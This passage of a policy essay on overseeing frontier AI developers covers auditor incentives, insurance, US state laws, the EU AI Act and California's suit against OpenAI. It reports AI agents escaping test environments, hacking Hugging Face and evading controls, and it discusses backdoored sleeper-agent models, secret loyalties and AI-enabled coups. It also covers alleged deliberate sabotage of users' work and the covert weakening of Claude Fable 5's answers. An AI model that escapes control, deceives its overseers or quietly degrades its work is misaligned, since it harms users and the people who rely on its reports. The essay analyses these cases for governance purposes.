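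How well the threat of losing a licence deters lenient reports depends mainly on how likely the government is to notice them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a verifier's contract with a developer is worth $20 million over several years, and that a critical report makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to leave. A critical report then costs the verifier an expected 0.4 × $20 million = $8 million. Suppose also that the verifier's licence is worth $50 million, and that it loses the licence if the government notices leniency. If the government notices only after a disaster, and the chance of one is 1%, leniency costs an expected 0.01 × $50 million = $0.5 million, so the verifier makes more money by being lenient. If the government independently repeats 20% of assessments and always catches a lenient one, leniency costs an expected 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million, which is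 more than the $8 million cost of a critical report.

The FRONTIER Act contains the beginnings of such checks. The Commerce official could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. But the bill doesn't require a minimum number of these assessments, and a busy official might order very few. The bill would also let a verifier keep its licence after a client's model failed if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This is a good rule because it rewards verifiers for documenting problems.

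The comparison with Gujarat raises doubts about IVOs. Gujarat's auditors were already certified and could lose their certification, yet nearly a third of their audits were false. The regulator rarely did more than a formal review of the reports. IVOs under the federal bill would have far better access than those auditors, and their reports would be read more carefully, but the developer would choose them, just as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors.

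A public body could choose the verifier instead. Random assignment every year would probably work badly for AI, because a verifier may need months to learn a developer's systems. The public body could appoint a verifier for a fixed term of perhaps three years. The developer could reject one or two candidates on security grounds, but could not dismiss the verifier once appointed. Most of the IVO model could stay, with private verifiers competing to impress the public body.

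Competition among verifiers might also work better than critics fear if customers care about quality. A bank buying an AI system could insist that a strict verifier had checked it, just as investors may prefer a company with a respected auditor. But customers can't easily tell a strict verifier from a lenient one before something goes wrong.

### Insurance instead

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect the developer carefully and charge more for dangerous practices. In the 19th century, for example, American companies that insured steam boilers sent engineers to inspect them, because each explosion cost the insurer money.

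A developer could still look for the cheapest insurer, but an insurer that won business by ignoring risks would eventually have to pay for the resulting losses, while an IVO that did the same might never pay anything. This advantage is greatest for losses that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, such as AI agents deleting customers' files or leaking their data.

It applies much less to the worst accidents, because an insurer's loss stops at the limit of the policy. In the earlier example, a delay costs a developer $5 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion accident by 0.1 percentage points. If the policy covers $10 billion, the delay is worth 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million to the insurer. The insurer would offer a discount of at most $10 million for a delay that costs the developer 500 times as much.

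Nuclear power has the same problem. American reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to cover the rest. A shared fund for AI developers would give each company a reason it now lacks to care about the others' safety. But $16 billion would cover only a tiny part of the harm in the worst cases.

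Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. They prefer risks that don't all go wrong together, but one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers might refuse to offer cover, and a law requiring it would then amount to a ban on frontier development unless the government provided the insurance.

Freedman and Hadfield think insurance depends on verification, because insurers currently have no trusted outside source of information on how risky a developer is. If they are right, insurers could pay verifiers and rely on their reports for ordinary losses, but a public body would still have to set the standard for losses too large to insure.

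### Four ways to pay

The money for auditing could come from the developer, a compulsory levy on the industry, donors or taxpayers.

| Who pays | Example | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Accenture's work for Anthropic | Easy to start and to expand | The auditor fears losing the client |
| A levy on the industry | The PCAOB, though not the audits it inspects | No single company controls the money | The industry lobbies to keep the levy low |
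| Donors | METR | The auditor needs no fees from the company | Donors may have interests of their own or lose interest |
| The state | The UK's AISI | No commercial ties to developers | Politicians can cut the budget, and pay may be too low |

METR takes no fees for its risk assessments, but it has accepted free use of models from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. It relies on donations and reportedly has $71 million in commitments, which is a lot for an evaluator but would not pay for audits of the whole industry for long. If a continuous audit at one of the two highest assurance levels cost $5 million a year, auditing five developers would use up the whole sum in less than three years and leave nothing for research.

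Donors can have conflicts of interest too. AVERI, which works on audit standards, lists its funders in *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage). They include Fathom, a company that works on insurance for AI, and some current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, also funds AVERI. No single donor provides most of the money. This is healthier than depending on one client, but donations can still tie evaluators to the industry.

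Auditors who refuse companies' money still need their cooperation, and this need influenced how METR and Redwood wrote their report on the Hugging Face attack. Because a company can withdraw access, it has some of the same influence over an auditor that paying a fee would give it. METR lacks the protection that auditors had in Gujarat, where plants couldn't turn away the auditor assigned to them.

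The best arrangement for the largest developers is probably to fund audits through a levy on them, with a public body choosing the auditor and the law guaranteeing the auditor access. The cost is not a serious obstacle. A levy of $6 million a year per developer, for example, would cover a $5 million audit and $1 million of repeat checks. Over three years, each developer would pay $18 million, less than 0.2% of the $10 billion in AI spending that would bring it under the FRONTIER Act's IVO rules.

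A public body funded by a levy might also become lenient if its budget depended on the industry's political support, and it would then be lenient towards every developer at once. Donor-funded evaluators would still be a useful check on the official ones, since they could publish findings that the public body preferred to ignore.

### Who would do the work?

Money alone won't produce enough auditors quickly. Freedman and Hadfield argue that technical talent isn't lacking, because METR, Apollo, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the big accounting firms already have much of the expertise. They are right that a legal requirement would create jobs and attract people. But the organisations they list are mostly small or have little experience with alignment.

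If five developers each needed 30 auditors, five times the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 150 people in total. That is about a quarter of everyone who worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025, and many people in that field worked for the companies that need auditing. Accountants and security specialists could check records and access controls, leaving alignment experts free to judge the alignment evidence.

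Brundage wants the body that oversees the auditors to be an AI version of the PCAOB, outside the civil service so that it could pay better than the government. Good salaries would help it compete with the companies for staff, though they probably wouldn't match what a leading developer can offer in shares.

The shortage of auditors would also make it harder to punish a bad one. Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four, and losing another would leave many big companies with little choice. If only three organisations could assess a frontier developer, an official would hesitate to revoke the licence of one, and the threat would deter them less because they would know this.

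Strict rules on independence would further reduce the supply of auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. The regulations would determine whether METR, with its free model access and its staff's friendships at the companies, could qualify. The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take on a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified.

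## What does the law require, and who can enforce it?

A law can require an AI company to publish a safety policy, to follow it, or to have an adequate one. Suppose a developer's entire policy is to test each new model for one hour. The developer would meet the first requirement by posting the policy online and the second by running the test. An official could object that an hour is too short only if the law required adequate safeguards.

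California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers publish a policy and follow it. The European Union also requires them to reduce the risks from their models, regardless of what is in their policies.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, lists ten matters that these companies' safety frameworks must describe. They include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the risks of internal deployment and the use of outside evaluators, though companies don't have to hire any.

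When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including their results and the role outsiders played. It can do this in a system card. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see the summaries sent to the office.

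The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. It would take 5,000 violations at the maximum penalty to equal the $5 billion cost of the safety delay in the earlier example.

The duty to follow a framework is still a gain, because companies faced no penalty for breaking the promises they made in Seoul. But it is easiest to enforce when the promises are specific. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so to win a case over Astra, the attorney general would have to prove that its safeguards fell short of a standard OpenAI had worded itself. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within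 30 days. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law doesn't forbid that, and it may even encourage companies to promise less.

SB 53 gives the state no new power to inspect a company or test a model. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

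The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
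- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test meant to provoke this

The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and nobody has reported damage near $1 billion, so only the last category might cover it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, not their willingness to evade its controls, so lawyers could argue about whether the exception for tests applies. Even if OpenAI had to report the attack, the report would have been confidential. The public would have seen it only in an anonymised yearly summary, which starts in 2027.

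### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page copies most of SB 53, including both thresholds and the four kinds of incident. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

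The bigger difference is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and demand more reporting, and large developers pay for it through a levy. Before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, they must also file a statement with the office, but the statement covers owners and contact details, not safety. The Act does not give the office power to set a limit on risk or to block a dangerous model.

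In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and that she signed the weaker replacement on 27 March 2026. The replacement does not ban unreasonable risk. The original rule would have been hard to enforce, because officials would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable without an accepted test for alignment. Under the replacement, the company makes that decision.

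Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The disclosure duties begin in 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in 2028. The penalties, set out in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), match New York's, and only the attorney general can seek them.

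The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from requiring companies to document their safety processes to requiring them to show that the processes work as intended. That should catch a company that skips its own tests. But an auditor who checks compliance would pass the developer whose policy calls for one-hour tests, as long as each test lasted an hour. The developer also hires the auditor, which could make the auditor lenient.

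### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of such models to test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models adequately secure. A developer could follow its own policy and still break this law if the policy left a serious risk in place.

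A Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Its signatories must define in advance how much risk they will accept, justify that choice, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that limit. They must send the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model. They must normally also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Companies therefore still propose the standard, but a public body can find it inadequate.

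Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, SpaceXAI (then xAI) signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance another way. Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026, but the AI Office may have a framework from Mistral that outsiders have never seen, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where they are needed to deal with the risks.

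The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

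These powers come closest to those of aviation and medicines regulators, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model. The Act's duties also apply to models on the EU market, so it is unclear how far they reach a research model that a company uses only for its own work in San Francisco. The American state laws explicitly cover internal use, which is where the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from.

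### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

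The one-page document commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). As in Illinois, this assessment covers whether the controls work as the company intended, but not whether the intended controls are adequate.

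The passage doesn't specify how often the evaluator visits, what it may see, who pays it or whether it can publish. Business Standard notes that the Accord also sets no common testing method or auditor. One company could comply by having six evaluators in its offices for a year, and another by having a consultant there for a week.

Nobody can enforce the Accord directly. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord could still matter in court, because the signatories publicly declared that they are "committed to doing this". A company that advertised independent assessments and never had any might be deceiving its customers, which consumer protection law already forbids.

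| Instrument | What it takes from the company | What the company must disclose | Who may inspect | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Some control over informing the public | Framework and risk summaries to the public; serious incidents to the state | Nobody new | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Some control over informing the public | As in California, plus owners and contacts | Nobody new | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
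| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, and part of the checking | Framework, model reports and serious incidents | An independent auditor the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million | 2027; framework and audits 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The last word on the standard, testing and release in the EU | Technical documents and serious incidents to the Commission; a summary of training data to the public | The Commission or its experts | 3% of turnover or €15 million | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
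| White House Accord | Nothing | Nothing to the public | An auditor or evaluator, on unspecified terms | None | September 2026 |

### Voluntary, state or federal?

The best argument for voluntary rules is that nobody yet knows what good rules would be, and that tests written into law would soon be out of date. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and acknowledged that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

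That is a good reason to keep technical tests out of statutes, but not to omit penalties, because a law can punish a false statement or a hidden incident without specifying any test. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared safeguards for AI with those for cars, such as better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Traffic laws apply to all drivers, whereas voluntary AI rules reach only the companies that agree to them.

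Supporters of federal rules that override state law argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state, that the expertise on weapons and foreign hackers is mostly in Washington, and that fifty sets of rules could be expensive to follow and might conflict. Levi and colleagues already describe the state laws as an "emerging patchwork". States accept the same reasoning for their own cities. SB 53 overrides local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois overrides local regulation of AI altogether.

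So far, though, the state laws are mostly alike. Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds used in California and New York. A company that meets the shortest deadline for reporting an incident also meets the longer ones. California and New York let officials accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar arrangement in Illinois that also covers audits and the reduction of catastrophic risk.

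State officials reply that the federal government hasn't acted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom stressed the "absence of a comprehensive federal framework" when he signed the bill. *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's Office, says Rob Bonta opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws because the technology changes quickly and states can respond quickly. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't override a state law by itself.

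Whether overriding the state laws would make the public safer depends on what replaces them. The FRONTIER Act would block new state rules on verification, but it would let a federal official suspend a model, a power that no state law grants. If only the Accord replaced the state laws, the override would remove the penalties for breaking a published framework without replacing them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

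On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under laws much older and broader than SB 53. One forbids unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI broke it by misleading the public about the safety of its products and by testing dangerous models without enough safeguards. The other is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community.

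The case centres on the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta's office calls it "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports further allegations that agents entered foreign government databases holding sensitive health information and gained administrator-level access to critical parts of OpenAI's own systems.

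The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it had notified more than 100 organisations, since one incident can affect several organisations and another none. Without a definition of losing control, though, the count doesn't show how serious the incidents were. Eighty cases of an agent opening a forbidden web page would be much less alarming than eighty attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

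California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general, will continue to do so, and has shared information. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas during an investigation, but he has to ask a court to enforce them if a company resists. Now that he has sued, he can demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision. Outsiders could learn more about OpenAI's testing this way than from SB 53's reports, though the judge may keep trade secrets sealed.

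OpenAI's main reply is that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar behaviour, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too. If every careful developer had the same problem, it would be harder to call OpenAI's conduct unfair. But a whole industry can be careless, and NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

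Nothing in the complaint has been proved. A court will have to decide whether OpenAI's statements misled people, whether its testing was legally unfair, and whether break-ins at particular organisations amount to a nuisance to the public at large. California's courts have extended nuisance law before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that companies were liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier.

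The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The unfair competition law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each one. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be 80 × $2,500 = $200,000, which is very little for OpenAI. If each misleading message to a customer counted, the maximum could be far higher. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million under this law and a related one for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because the courts counted about 240,000 violations.

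A court order could matter more than the penalty. California wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices, so the judge might set conditions for how the company tests its agents. Those conditions would bind only OpenAI and could take years to arrive. California also has a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times reports that investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that this investment hasn't made the state lenient.

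### The federal investigation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. An FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September 2026, the day after the White House signing. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. Many FTC investigations never lead to a case, and this one is not a finding that any company broke the law.

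The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include false claims about safety testing. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead it obtains an order, often for 20 years, and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks it.

Such an order can also require outside assessments, but their value depends on their terms. In 2012, the FTC ordered Facebook to have its privacy practices independently assessed every two years. The accounting firm PwC, which Facebook hired, found the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019.

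## Should so few people decide, and who else could?

Some objections concern who decides and who may use the technology. These would remain even if the AI companies were completely competent and honest, so that OpenAI kept all its promises and Anthropic never lost control of a test.

### Risk without consent

When OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough, it accepted a risk for people worldwide, most of whom had never heard of Astra. Even if OpenAI chose the same level of risk a wise regulator would have chosen, those people could not reject the choice or replace whoever made it.

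Companies often impose risks on people who never agreed to them, as a chemical plant does on its neighbours. But a legislature decides how much danger the plant may create, and the neighbours can vote against the legislators. American voters elected a president who opposes strict limits on AI, which gives AI companies some democratic justification in the United States but none in Brazil or Kenya, where people would also die in a pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help.

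Better alignment can temporarily make the public worse off. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the "dangerous valley" in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would earn its developer $1 billion and benefit customers by another $1 billion. An accident would do $50 billion of harm, of which the developer would have to pay $10 billion. The developer can expect to profit from releasing the model if the chance of an accident is below 10%, because 0.1 × $10 billion = $1 billion. Society as a whole can expect to benefit only if the chance is below 4%, because 0.04 × $50 billion = $2 billion. Alignment work that lowers the chance from above 10% to between 4% and 10% could therefore lead to a release that is expected to do more harm than good.

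If alignment research cuts the chance of harm from 20% to 8%, the developer releases a model that it would otherwise have held back, even though the expected harm is still $4 billion, twice the benefit. More research could bring the expected harm below the benefit, but until then somebody other than the developer would have to block the release.

### The same mistake at every company

The leading developers use similar training methods, read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Both companies look for misbehaviour by reading their models' chains of thought, so both might miss it if models learned to hide their reasoning. In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered within weeks of one another that their agents had got out of their test environments.

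The models make similar mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Shared mistakes can reduce some risks and increase others. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance of releasing a catastrophically flawed model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. If all five would make the same mistake, the chance is only 2%, but nobody is likely to spot the flaw in advance, and no company has a sound model to fall back on. More developers would therefore help if they used different methods and checked one another's work, but would add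 more chances of disaster if they only released more models.

### Using AI to seize power

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a leader with AI systems that fight and govern would no longer need people who might refuse.

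Letting so few people control AI raises three worries. A head of state or a company's chief executive could have AI systems built to obey only him. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the successors it helps build. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

Nobody is known to have tried any of this, and replacing an army would take much more capable systems than today's. The secret loyalty has the best experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

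The objection to letting so few people decide gets stronger as alignment improves, because a model that reliably does what its developer wants will do terrible things if the developer wants them. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem". Davidson and colleagues recommend firm rules against models helping with coups, outside audits to check models for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems so that none has sole access. A company's board could help if it learned of a planned coup and could still remove the people behind it.

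### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

A company can also cite safety as a reason to keep others out. Critics accused Anthropic of this within hours of Claude Fable 5's release on 9 June 2026.

Fable had filters for requests about hacking and biology, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. A user who set one off got an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a notice about the switch. Anthropic treated requests for help with building frontier AI differently. Its safeguards for these would "not be visible to the user", according to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic would alter the prompt or adjust the model so that Fable still answered, but less effectively. The limits covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many machines. Anthropic expected them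 to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic's reason was that Fable might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how serious that risk was. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) adds that the company's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that filters would stop the people most willing to break those terms.

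Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's policy of covertly limiting Claude Fable 5's capabilities strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, called a model that gets less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, critics also feared that academic researchers testing Fable on AI development could publish misleading results without knowing that Anthropic had weakened the answers.

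Anthropic apologised the next day and made the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible filters take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. It said hidden limits could be narrower, with few false alarms, and had let it release Fable sooner. The explanation is believable, but it means Anthropic put a quick release ahead of being open with its users.

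The change addressed the secrecy but not the exclusion. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, quoted in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Under his rule, the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. In theory, the frontier would then stop advancing and rivals would catch up.

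Howard's rule tests whether a company will accept the burden of its own safety argument. Anthropic could reply that its safeguards are better than most, which the AI Safety Index supports, and that progress elsewhere is therefore more dangerous. But Anthropic would then be judging its competitors, and it profits whenever it finds one unsafe. The 14-day wait Anthropic has since imposed on its own use of new models goes a small way towards meeting Howard's rule.

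Other complaints about Anthropic are similar. According to Mowshowitz, the critic Nathan Calvin objected when the company said, after the White House signing, that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this can use safety to justify almost anything that keeps it in first place.

The June episode also made later denials harder to believe. By late November, users were complaining that Claude ruined their work on purpose, and Anthropic denied training it to do so, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, spokesman Edwin Arbus said that Anthropic had weakened answers about AI research only during Fable 5's first two days. He acknowledged that the newer Fable 5.2 has limited ability in AI research, but said this was different from sabotage. He blamed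 the complaints on excessive caution, which Anthropic had also seen in its internal work and in Opus 5.5, a model without those limits.

The evidence of sabotage is poor. Some users asked Claude to explain itself and treated its apology as a confession, but the software founder Drew Breunig pointed out that chatbots apologise even when they were right. Breunig still thinks Anthropic has lost the trust of people who work at the frontier of AI. Someone who gets a bad answer from Fable 5.2 about training a model can't easily tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary error.

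Similar choices affect other sciences. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that over the summer Fable still switched to a weaker model for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so scientists could not use it for professional drug development. These limits are much easier to justify on safety grounds, since the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. In September, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had set up an access programme for biologists with the US government. Involving the government doesn't guarantee fair decisions, but Anthropic no longer has to decide alone which scientists get the best tools.

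### Would many developers be better than a few?

A small industry is easier to supervise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that governments could oversee frontier AI by focusing on five to ten companies. Many of the steps in making advanced AI chips can be done by only one to three companies, whereas each controlled good used in nuclear technology has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A few companies can also agree on a common standard more easily than fifty could. Belfield acknowledges that these advantages would shrink if someone found a way to train frontier models with far fewer chips.

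Lambert instead wants a strong supply of open models that people can download, study and change. He doubts that a private company could keep sole control of such a powerful technology for long, and expects governments would eventually take it over if it were not open. Open models would address the complaint about exclusion and make it harder for one group to have AI that nobody else has. But nobody can recall them, as with DeepSeek's models, whereas Anthropic can withdraw Fable in an afternoon. If researchers discovered next year that an open model could help design a new virus, its developer could only warn people.

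OpenAI has long argued for spreading access without giving away its best models. Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) proposes solving alignment first and then making superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". If billions of people can use powerful AI, they can defend themselves with it, share in the wealth and find uses that no company would have thought of.

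That is a good argument against reserving the best systems for a small elite, but having access to a system doesn't mean controlling it. OpenAI's customers use its models on terms the company can change, and it still reserves Astra's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Altman's plan also depends on alignment being solved first, and OpenAI would be among those declaring it solved.

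Handing control to a government would not solve the problem of concentrated power. Presidents and generals are among the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most, because they already command armies. Splitting up the decisions may be safer. A small number of companies could still develop frontier AI while someone else sets the safety standard, or several bodies could have the power to block a release.

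### What the alternatives would change

Each alternative would take some of the five functions away from the companies.

| Alternative | Functions it would move | Who would take them over | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding of outside research | Part of research | Universities and nonprofits | £27 million in the UK by February 2026 |
| Public or international laboratory | All five, if it replaced the companies | One government or several | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
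| Licensing | Standard, release, some testing | A regulator | About $1 billion a year at the scale of the NRC |
| Public input | Part of the standard | Ordinary citizens | Up to several million dollars per exercise |
| Negotiated halt | Standard and release | Governments, by treaty | The benefits of AI that nobody builds |

### Paying for alignment research elsewhere

The UK's AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and AISI had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. Researchers can get up to £1 million each, and some also get computing power.

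Guest and colleagues advise public funders to choose the risk-reducing work that companies neglect because it does little for their products. Otherwise, a grant may only replace money that a company would have spent anyway. They also suggest sharing some findings only with groups that work on reducing risk.

The main objection is that this leaves the most important decisions with the companies. Outsiders could discover a better alignment method, but OpenAI would still choose whether to use it and when to release the model. The fund is also tiny. Its £27 million is less than 0.5% of the $10 billion in AI spending that would bring a developer under the FRONTIER Act's verification rules. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of it, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also backed the fund. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects AISI picked, but a fund meant to be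 independent of the companies would be safer without it.

### A public laboratory

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with the companies. The partnership would start with a pilot project, expand if that went well, absorb the remaining private projects and finally seek agreements with rival states. He thinks a joint laboratory could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by large technology companies or by one country.

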